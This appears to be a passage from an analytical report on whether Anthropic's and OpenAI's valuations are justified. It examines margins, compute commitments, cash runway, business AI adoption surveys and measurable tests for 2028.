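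People who expect models to become interchangeable often compare them to databases. Bersin argues in *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* that businesses in the 1990s gradually stopped caring which database they used and concentrated on the applications. He sells an AI product that works with most models, so cheaper models would help his business. The comparison is less discouraging for AI companies than he intends, because Oracle made large profits from databases long after free ones became available. It could do so largely because moving a company's data was difficult. AI companies have less of that protection, since a customer can send its next request to a different model without moving anything else.

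### How to tell whether the money is moving

The most direct evidence would be what the same customers pay for frontier models before and after they adopt an open-weight model. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on Claude and then starts using DeepSeek for half its tokens. If its Claude bill falls to $50, Anthropic has lost revenue. If the bill stays at $100 because DeepSeek does work that nobody did before, Anthropic has a smaller share of the tokens but the same revenue. Ramp could probably make this comparison from its payment data, and Anthropic could make it from its own accounts.

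Without those records, spending on frontier models for coding is more informative than any share of tokens, because so much of the money is spent there. A fall in that spending would support premise 2 if total spending on coding kept rising and spending on models like Kimi K3 also rose. A fall in Anthropic's sales while OpenAI's rose would show only that customers had switched frontier suppliers.

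Prices need to be read together with sales. In July, Anthropic's tokens on Vercel cost 4.4 times the average for other companies' tokens, up from 3.4 times in June. That ratio rises when customers buy more cheap tokens from other companies, even if Anthropic's sales don't grow. It can also fall without hurting Anthropic, if the company cuts prices and sells enough extra tokens to make up for it. Lower prices combined with flat or falling revenue would be a much worse sign. The closest example is four weeks of flat spending on OpenRouter in the autumn, but that data covers a tiny part of the market and combines open and closed models.

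## Checking how much revenue is left after computing costs

A price cut hurts a frontier company even if every customer stays, because its computing bill doesn't fall with its prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and 27% on other costs, excluding pay in shares and gifts to charity. If its prices had been 15% lower and customers had bought no more, it would have had no revenue left after these costs (own calculation).

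### Serving customers and training the next model

Serving customers means running a finished model on their requests, so the cost rises with use. Training the next model costs the same no matter how many people end up using it.

Serving customers costs Anthropic little relative to what it charges them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is about $15 of every $100 in revenue, which matches the gross margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

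It still made an operating loss over those six months, because research and training had to come out of the $85. Its whole computing bill was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of that went on serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The rest, about $40 of each $100 sale (own calculation), went mostly on research and development. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the whole computing bill, so it must include other spending.)

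A company in this position could become very profitable by ending its research, but only briefly, because open-weight models catch up within months and customers mostly buy recent models. Training is therefore closer to a running cost than a one-off investment, so the 85% margin is a poor guide to what shareholders will eventually receive.

The hopeful case is that revenue will grow faster than research costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, and had only $4.5 billion of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing expense was 4.3 times as high (own calculation). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company's compute spending has also grown fourfold a year over a longer period, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

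### Marketplace fees

Nearly half of Claude sales go through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Assuming a 20% fee, as earlier, they kept about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or 10% of Anthropic's revenue (own calculation).

The $2.4 billion cost of serving probably excludes these fees, since it is close to the cost of computing alone under Downing's split of the computing bill. Including the fees would lower the gross margin from 85% to about 75% (own calculation). It would not change Anthropic's operating result, because the company's total costs already include them.

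### Nine months of accounts

Anthropic added third-quarter results to its prospectus on November 2. The table combines figures from that amendment, as Rijo, Nolan and Sacra report them, with the half-year figures. Some of the first-quarter costs and results, adjusted amounts and percentages are this report's own calculations.

| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
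|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% | 57% |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +4.2 |

Anthropic's spending on computing rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third (own calculation). If the 80-cent rate continued, growth would add very little profit.

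Anthropic blames $5 billion of computing it rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost a third less under a long contract, the adjusted operating margin would have been about 25% instead of 15% (own calculation). The explanation is plausible, but long contracts save money only if Anthropic has enough customers to use the capacity for years.

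The adjusted result leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, which included $2 billion for matching employees' donations in the third quarter. Leaving out the donations is reasonable for judging the business, but pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company. Leaving out only the $2 billion gives a third-quarter margin of about 8% (own calculation), compared with −3% as reported and 15% as adjusted.

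### Six results for the same half-year

Reports of Anthropic's profits conflict even when they cover the same six months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the last three figures in this table, and the second figure was calculated for this report.

| First half of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion |
| Net result without the charges on convertible notes | −$8.4 billion |
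| Operating result | −$0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9 billion |
| Cash from operations, after equipment purchases | +$3.45 billion |

Convertible notes, which let a lender take shares instead of repayment, explain the biggest difference. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion on notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion, and the share price then triples. The notes are now worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss although it has paid out no cash. In nine months, Anthropic's rising valuation produced $94.3 billion of these and similar charges, out of a net loss of $104 billion. Mowshowitz dismisses the first-half charge because the notes have in effect already converted. Conversion does leave existing owners with a smaller share of the company, but a full share count captures that.

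Several accounts confuse these measures. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing, but Anthropic's operating expenses totaled $17.5 billion, and its revenue nearly covered them. Damodaran's first-half operating loss of over $8 billion is the figure in the second row of the table, which includes costs outside normal operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a 2025 net loss of almost $42 billion, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total spending that year.

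Cash is the right measure for a valuation, and Anthropic looks healthier by that measure. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, or 20% of revenue. But that share fell from 24% in the first half to 16% in the third quarter (own calculations), and some of the cash probably came from interest. At an assumed 4% a year, the company's cash and short-term investments would have earned about $1.3 billion in the third quarter, nearly half of that quarter's operating cash flow (own calculation).

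### $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic rents nearly all its computing capacity, so its contracts involve much larger sums than its past spending. It bought only $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

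The amended prospectus of November 10 lists a total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure. The yearly averages are my own calculation, based on the timing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
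| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $39 billion a year. The lower average after 2030 is little reassurance, because some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, and Anthropic will need new chips to keep using that power.

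Earlier reports put the total at $517 billion or $518 billion. Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026) relayed the first figure in early September from a count by The Information. Anthropic did not publish its prospectus until seven weeks later, so outsiders had to add up individual deals. In October, Parekh reported a total of up to $750 billion from a draft of the prospectus, but as much as $150 billion of that was for deals still in negotiation.

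The first public version left the total blank, so newspapers continued to disagree about it. Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion, while Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a lower figure. Anthropic was also still signing contracts, and its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. Even $900.9 billion is incomplete, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside the total.

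Some of these spending commitments are firmer than others. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it uses less capacity. Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion is non-cancellable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore avoid paying most of the nearly $45 billion total, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity.

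Customers have committed to buy far less, with $13.8 billion of contracted future sales at the end of September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company that orders too little computing capacity loses customers to rivals, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay for it. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

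OpenAI's position looks weaker. Parekh puts its computing commitments at $750 billion in September, and Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing spending in 2026 alone. That equals its run-rate revenue in November and probably exceeds its actual revenue for the year, since third-quarter revenue was only about $10 billion. OpenAI projects a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. The $122 billion it raised in March and the $15 billion raised by mid-November would cover about half of that, not counting any cash it already had (own calculation).

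### How long Anthropic's cash would last

The following stress case is this report's own, and neither Anthropic nor any analyst has endorsed it. It starts with the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September and adds the $119.5 billion from the November share sales. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders were to sell some of the shares, which would have brought them about $2 billion at $83 each. Subtracting that leaves roughly $250 billion.

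In the first version, revenue stays at October's pace of $81 billion a year. Costs other than computing take 27% of revenue, as in the third quarter, leaving $59 billion a year for computing. Anthropic pays everything due under its computing commitments, evenly within each period, and buys no other capacity. In the second version, revenue grows 41% a year, the rate that the reference case for Anthropic's spring valuation requires. Both versions ignore interest, taxes and new borrowing.

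| Cash remaining at the end of | Revenue stays at $81 billion | Revenue grows 41% a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | $238 billion | $250 billion |
| September 2028 | $180 billion | $232 billion |
| September 2029 | $122 billion | $255 billion |
| September 2030 | $64 billion | $336 billion |
| December 2030 | $50 billion | $368 billion |

Anthropic could therefore stop growing and still pay its bills until the end of 2030. Without the share sales, its money would run out in the autumn of 2029. With them, it would run out before the end of 2030 only if revenue averaged less than about $65 billion a year, 20% below October's pace.

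The margin for error is smaller than that suggests. If the other $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments all fell due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the company with flat revenue would run out of cash around the end of 2029. To last through 2030, it would need average revenue of about $117 billion. It could cancel some contracts or cut research, but it would also find it hard to raise money once its sales had stopped growing. Damodaran gives it a bond rating of BB+, just below investment grade. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing, but that judgment is about a company that is still expanding.

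If its revenue grew 41% a year, Anthropic would bring in about $780 billion by the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion of payments would be 58% of that, the same share as in the third quarter. The contracts it has signed therefore fit the growth its spring valuation required. If Anthropic survives but its revenue stays flat, its current share price would not be justified, because the business would use up $200 billion instead of generating cash for its owners.

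### Who gets the computing when there isn't enough

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks that people discussing AI companies overlook the cost that matters, which is opportunity cost, the revenue lost because a chip that serves one customer can't serve another. Running chips costs little compared with buying them, so a company will keep all the chips it has busy. If it is short of capacity, it will choose the customers who pay the most.

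Thompson's example is Microsoft, whose cloud business grew less than investors expected in a quarter when it had plenty of demand. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said growth would have been over 40% if the company had given all its new AI chips to cloud customers. Microsoft had used many of them for its own products and research, so its cloud growth depended on how it chose to divide the chips.

The same decision could make frontier AI look like a niche product. Suppose customers want 60 security jobs at $10 each and 200 ordinary jobs at $4 each.

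| | Capacity for 100 jobs | Capacity for 260 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Security jobs sold | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary jobs sold | 40 | 200 |
| Revenue | $760 | $1,400 |
| Security's share of revenue | 79% | 43% |
| Average price per job | $7.60 | $5.38 |

Demand is the same in both columns. When there is too little capacity, security brings in most of the revenue, so an observer might wrongly conclude that few people want the model for anything else.

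There is good evidence that computing capacity was short in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though it warned that the two are hard to compare. Thompson predicted in April that Anthropic would buy more capacity and pay "dearly for the privilege", and the $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter fits that prediction. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid so much extra if it had idle chips.

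Thompson also expected Anthropic to charge more to cover this expense, but the company cut its prices. A seller that can't serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices unless it fears losing them to a rival, so Anthropic probably faced both a capacity shortage and competition.

The argument therefore weakens premise 3, that few uses need the best model, but does little to support the valuations. As new capacity arrives, sales should spread to more kinds of work, but customers will tend to pay less for the added work. In the example, revenue rises 84% while the number of jobs rises 160%, so the seller gains only if the extra capacity costs less than the revenue it adds.

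### Comparing the results with 25% and 40%

The calculations of required revenue assume that the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash in the reference case, or 40% in the optimistic one. Anthropic's cash from operations after equipment purchases was 21% of revenue in the first half of 2026 (own calculation), so 25% is plausible. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier told investors to expect a similar share in 2028, with $17 billion of cash flow on $70 billion of revenue (24%). Its revenue passed the $70 billion annual pace two years early, but at a lower margin.

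Anthropic's 85% gross margin is far above the 40% to 50% that PitchBook requires, even after an allowance for marketplace fees.

The next table shows how much Anthropic could spend on computing at each cash margin, assuming a 20% tax rate, other costs at 27% of revenue, and serving costs at 15% (own calculations).

| Share of revenue | First half of 2026 | At a 25% cash margin | At a 40% cash margin |
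|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | 55% | 42% | 23% |
| Computing other than serving customers | 40% | 27% | 8% |

To reach a 25% margin, Anthropic would have to cut the share of revenue it spends on research computing by about a third. Cheaper long-term capacity could provide much of that cut if prices hold. To reach 40%, it would have to cut the share by four fifths while competing with companies that release a new model every month or two. Even if other costs fell by ten percentage points as the company grew, it could spend only 18% of revenue on research computing, less than half the first-half share. If the margin reaches only 25%, the lowest joint requirement for the spring valuations rises from $733 billion to $1.21 trillion.

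## Reading adoption figures and setting tests in advance

Estimates of the share of American businesses that use AI range from a quarter to more than half. Most of the spread comes from differences in method. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the surveys use different questions and sample different groups, so a gap between two of them doesn't show that either is wrong.

The table compares five measures. The Census Bureau's latest result comes from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the details of its survey come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The figures for workers come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* and from *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). The profit figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI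 in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Question | Sample | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Has the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks? | 1.2 million US businesses, 200,000 of them every two weeks | 25.0% yes |
| Ramp AI Index | None; Ramp checks whether a business paid for AI that month | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's payment data | 55.9% paid, September |
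| Gallup survey | How often do you use AI in your role? | Random sample of US employees | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily, August |
| GenAI Adoption Tracker | Do you use generative AI for your job? | US adults aged 18 to 64 | 45.2% of those with jobs, May |
| McKinsey survey | Has AI added anything to your organisation's operating profit? | 1,719 people in 97 countries | 37% yes, May–June |

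### Who uses AI, and how much

The Census Bureau's survey is the most representative of businesses, but a change in its question makes adoption rates hard to compare over time. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it began to ask about AI used in any business function, the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), because firms could now count marketing and administration.

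In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again to comply with an executive order, and the question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI". The new name seems to have made little difference. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% for the last weeks before the change, close to the latest 25.0%. It also gives 17.3% for November 2025, just after the earlier change, so the share of firms using AI really did grow by about two fifths in eleven months (own calculation).

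More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Among retailers, the share was around 14% in May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is more useful here because large customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

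Daily use shows a similar split between industries. In August, 44% of employees in technology used AI every day, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks. In February, 13% of employees across all industries used AI daily, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees that Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

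Most people who use AI at work don't use it for long. The tracker that Nordqvist cites estimates that generative AI accounts for 6.3% of all work hours and saves 2.2% of them. If users work the same hours as everyone else, the average user spends five or six hours of a 40-hour week using AI and saves about two hours (own calculation). Most firms that use AI also use it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

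### What users gain

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of AI users said it had made them more productive. But 37% of respondents saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, and only about 6% said that AI brought in at least 5% of profit and had a significant effect. These profit figures are respondents' opinions of their own employers, with no comparison group, so they may be too high or too low. The lack of change in the 37% figure is more informative, because the share of respondents whose organisations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% over the same year.

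An earlier survey found even less effect from AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week.

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers and found that the 9% who save eight or more hours a week with AI account for over half of all hours saved. In information and technology, 74% of workers save at least an hour a week, compared with 54% in banking and finance and 20% in hospitality. The sample came from online panels and was not random, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

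Productivity figures for the whole economy can't yet confirm or refute these gains. Wan and colleagues call the evidence from them "fairly muted", but the expected effect is small. If workers turned all the time they save into extra output, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher in total. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's launch to May 2026, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points a year (own calculation), which ordinary swings in the data could easily hide.

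Rising output per worker in industries that use a lot of AI may not be due to AI. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few such American industries, but they are also cutting staff. Output per worker rises whenever a company cuts staff faster than it loses sales, whatever the reason for the cuts.

### Use, spending and benefit

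Frontier companies earn nothing directly from much of the use that surveys count. An office worker who drafts emails with a free chatbot counts as a user in Gallup's survey but brings in no subscription revenue. A company that buys 1,000 seats and leaves most of them idle does bring in revenue, but it probably won't keep paying for the unused seats for long.

Payment data has the opposite weakness because it misses free tools and AI built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes. It also doesn't show how much a business uses what it buys. A firm with one $20 subscription counts as much in Ramp's 55.9% as a firm that spends $20 million.

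Employers also don't always capture the benefits of AI. If an employee saves an hour and goes home early, the employee benefits, but the saved hour doesn't increase operating profit. Employers may capture more of the gain as AI spreads. Lazer and colleagues found that among workers whose colleagues almost all use AI, 66% say their employer now expects more from them, compared with 25% where only a few colleagues use it.

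A valuation depends on spending, but customers won't keep spending more than the benefit is worth to them. As a rough estimate, if American employers spend $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits, time savings of 2.2% are worth about $330 billion. If every worker used AI as much as current users do, the savings would be worth about $730 billion (own calculations). That is almost exactly the lowest joint revenue that the spring valuations require, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to collect all of it, leaving their customers no net benefit.

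The estimate leaves out other countries, and also agents that do work nobody would have paid a person to do. Even so, it suggests that the companies can't reach the required revenue just by adding users like the ones they have, and that the average user also has to get much more out of AI.

### Is demand limited, or are firms slow?

Limited demand is one explanation for such wide but shallow use. Most jobs contain a few tasks, such as searching and drafting, that AI does well enough to be worth using, and the people with many such tasks already use it heavily. Gallup found that 49% of employees work for organisations that have introduced AI, but only 32% of employees use it a few times a week or more. Many people therefore seem to have access to AI but little reason to use it. The profit figures also fit this explanation, because organisations expanded their use of AI but no more of them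 saw a gain than before.

The other explanation is that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The larger gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that offices are at a similar stage. They estimate that language models could save workers substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of American occupations, but that people make little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large potential savings. Apart from limits such as physical work, the main obstacles are privacy and proprietary systems, which companies can deal with if they spend the time and money. The estimated savings may be too high, because the study had a model estimate them while playing the part of the worker.

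Firms that have changed how they work also report better results. In McKinsey's survey, organisations with large profit gains tended to have redesigned their workflows. Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms which use AI in more functions perform better commercially. But a well-run firm may train its staff, redesign its work and make more money for reasons unrelated to AI.

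The executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had done almost nothing so far also predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. Businesses have recently forecast their use of AI more accurately than its effects. TechInformed, citing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But in McKinsey's previous survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as now report that it did.

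Both explanations imply that the number of users will keep rising, so user counts can't distinguish between them. The explanations differ on what existing users will do. If demand is limited, the average user will still spend five or six hours a week with AI at the end of 2028, most firms will still use it in three or fewer functions, and the share of firms seeing an effect on profits will stay near 37%. If firms are reorganising, hours per user and functions per firm should rise first, followed by profits, starting with the firms that began early.

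The second explanation is hard to disprove because its defenders can always say that more time is needed. That is a reasonable defence if profits haven't risen, but much less so if hours of use and the number of business functions using AI haven't, since a firm that has spent two years reorganising around AI should at least be using more of it.

We can't tell from either explanation which models firms will buy. A bank could spend five years rebuilding its back office around agents and run them all on DeepSeek. Revenue may grow through progress, where better models open up new uses, or through diffusion, where more people adopt what already works (You and Bye). Diffusion slows after a few years and gives cheap models time to catch up. Companies that sell the best models therefore need progress to keep creating work that cheaper models can't do.

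### How fast revenue has to grow

Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion for Anthropic assumes revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. In the third quarter of 2026 the company was selling at a rate of $68 billion a year. If *g* is the yearly growth rate that connects the two figures in ten years, then

68 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 1,000

Dividing by 68 gives (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 14.7, and the tenth root of 14.7 is 1.31. Revenue therefore has to grow about 31% a year for ten years.

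The next table does the same for the revenue that other valuations of Anthropic require (own calculations). "Optimistic" and "reference" refer to Peterson's two sets of assumptions.

| What the revenue would justify | Revenue in ten years | Growth per year | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring price, optimistic | $386 billion | 19% | $20.2 billion | $24.0 billion |
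| December price, optimistic | $890 billion | 29% | $21.9 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Damodaran's valuation | $1,000 billion | 31% | $22.2 billion | $29.0 billion |
| Spring price, reference | $1,469 billion | 36% | $23.1 billion | $31.3 billion |
| December price, reference | $3,400 billion | 48% | $25.1 billion | $37.0 billion |

Anthropic should pass the early tests easily. Its sales in October were already running at about $20 billion a quarter, so they need to grow only about 10% more by the autumn of 2027 to stay on the 31% path. Missing such a low target would be strong evidence against the valuation. But Anthropic could meet it and still not justify the valuation, because growing by 31% will be much harder once revenue is in the hundreds of billions.

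Growth also tends to slow as companies get bigger, so a realistic path to $1 trillion in revenue starts with faster growth. If growth were 55% in the first year and then fell by five percentage points each year to 10%, revenue would reach about $1.07 trillion. On that path, Anthropic would take in $26 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and $39 billion in the same quarter of 2028 (own calculations).

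You and Bye suggest an earlier marker. They think that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models keep improving until then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops at that point. The combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October. If it kept growing by 25% every three months, it would reach about $276 billion by the end of August (own calculation), narrowly missing the marker. A trillion dollars for the whole industry would still fall well short of the $1.4 trillion that the two companies' December prices require, even on the optimistic assumptions.

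### The tests

The table sets a low and a high cut-off for each measure for the third quarter of 2028. A result between the two would favour neither view. The cut-offs are judgements, though most follow from the revenue and margins needed to justify the valuations.

| Measure | Where to find it | Latest value | Favours narrow use | Favours broad use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from outside coding and security | Not public; company filings could add it | Unknown | Under 25% | Over 50% |
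| What last year's customers spend now, compared with a year ago | Not public; the companies' billing records | Unknown | Under 100% | Over 131% |
| Price per token of top models compared with the best open-weight models | Vercel's gateway reports | At most about 3 times, July 2026 | Under 1.5 times, with flat revenue | Over 3 times, with rising revenue |
| Cash margin over four quarters, after equipment purchases | Anthropic's accounts | 21%, first half of 2026 | Under 15% | Over 25% |
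| Share of committed computing capacity in use | Not public; computing cost as a share of revenue is a substitute | Substitute: 58%, third quarter of 2026 | Substitute over 73% | Substitute under 42% |
| Daily use outside technology firms | Gallup's quarterly survey | Finance 29%, professional services 24%, seven other industries 8–17%, August 2026 | The seven still under 20% | Most of the seven over 25% |
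| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Anthropic's accounts | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Under $29 billion | Over $39 billion |

Revenue from outside coding and security is the most direct test of whether frontier AI companies depend on a few uses. If other work supplied only 25% of $1 trillion in revenue, coding and security would have to supply $750 billion. The generous estimate for security was $315 billion across all model makers, so coding would have to supply at least $435 billion (own calculation).

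To measure spending by existing customers, a company would list everyone who paid in the third quarter of 2027 and add up what those customers pay a year later, counting those who have left as zero. If 100 customers spent $1 million each, and a year later 10 have left and the other 90 spend $1.5 million each, the total has risen from $100 million to $135 million, or 135% of what it was. A company that stays above 131% meets the growth threshold without any new customers. Below 100%, it has to replace lost sales before it can grow. The published count of customers who spend over $1 million can't replace this measure, because it mixes new customers with old ones.

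Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing capacity even if customers don't use it, so idle capacity would raise computing's share of revenue. With other costs at 27% of revenue, a computing share of 73% leaves no cash. A share of 42% leaves 31% of revenue before tax, or a cash margin of about 25% after tax at 20%. Computing's share of revenue is an imperfect measure of idle capacity, because it also rises when Anthropic cuts its prices or spends more on training.

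This test will probably give a result before the others. Commitments of $70.7 billion fall due between October 2026 and September 2027. If that were the whole computing bill, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue over those twelve months to keep computing at 58% of revenue, or growth of roughly 25% a quarter. On the 31% path, revenue would be only about $80 billion, and the payments would take 88% of it (own calculations). The contracts therefore imply much faster growth in the next year than the valuation does, although Anthropic has enough cash to cover a shortfall for some time.

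The daily-use test assumes that the recent pace continues. Daily use across all industries rose three percentage points in six months. If daily use in the seven lagging industries rose at that rate for two years, it would reach between 20% and 29% (own calculation).

Some results may well support the valuations while others count against them. Daily use could double in hospitals and shops while the price ratio fell to 1.5. AI would then be broadly useful, and the premise about few uses would be wrong, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still miss the required revenue because cheap models were doing the work. Use could also stay narrow while coding brought in enough money to keep the revenue targets within reach. Each measure therefore tests only one premise, and anyone defending or rejecting the valuations also needs the revenue and cash figures.

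### What cannot settle it

Using share prices as evidence would be circular, because the question is whether those prices are justified. If Anthropic's share price doubled, the company would need about twice as much revenue to justify it, even though customers had not bought any more AI.

Token counts can rise while revenue falls. For example, if the average price of a token drops by 90% and use grows fivefold, revenue halves.

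One strong quarter is weak evidence because customers move between suppliers after each major release. Combining both companies' figures over four consecutive quarters would cancel out much of that movement.

Spending on data centres doesn't measure demand for AI either, because it reflects how much revenue the builders expect, and they may be wrong. Lichtenberg reports that companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, nearly eight times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (own calculation).

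Sales between companies that invest in each other are the easiest to misread. Peterson notes that some investors in the model makers also sell them computing, so they can gain from those sales as well as from their shares. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a model maker. The model maker spends the money renting computing from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The cloud company and the chipmaker together report $16 billion of sales, although no user of AI has paid anything.

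In that example the model maker's own revenue doesn't rise, because money from investors isn't revenue. It would rise if an investor also agreed to buy access to the models. If the investor then resells the access or puts it into a product that outside customers pay for, the demand is real. Google and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares in November, but Claude sales through their marketplaces still reflect real demand when an outside business pays the bill. Access that an investor buys for its own staff is weaker evidence of demand, because the purchase may be one of the terms of the investment.
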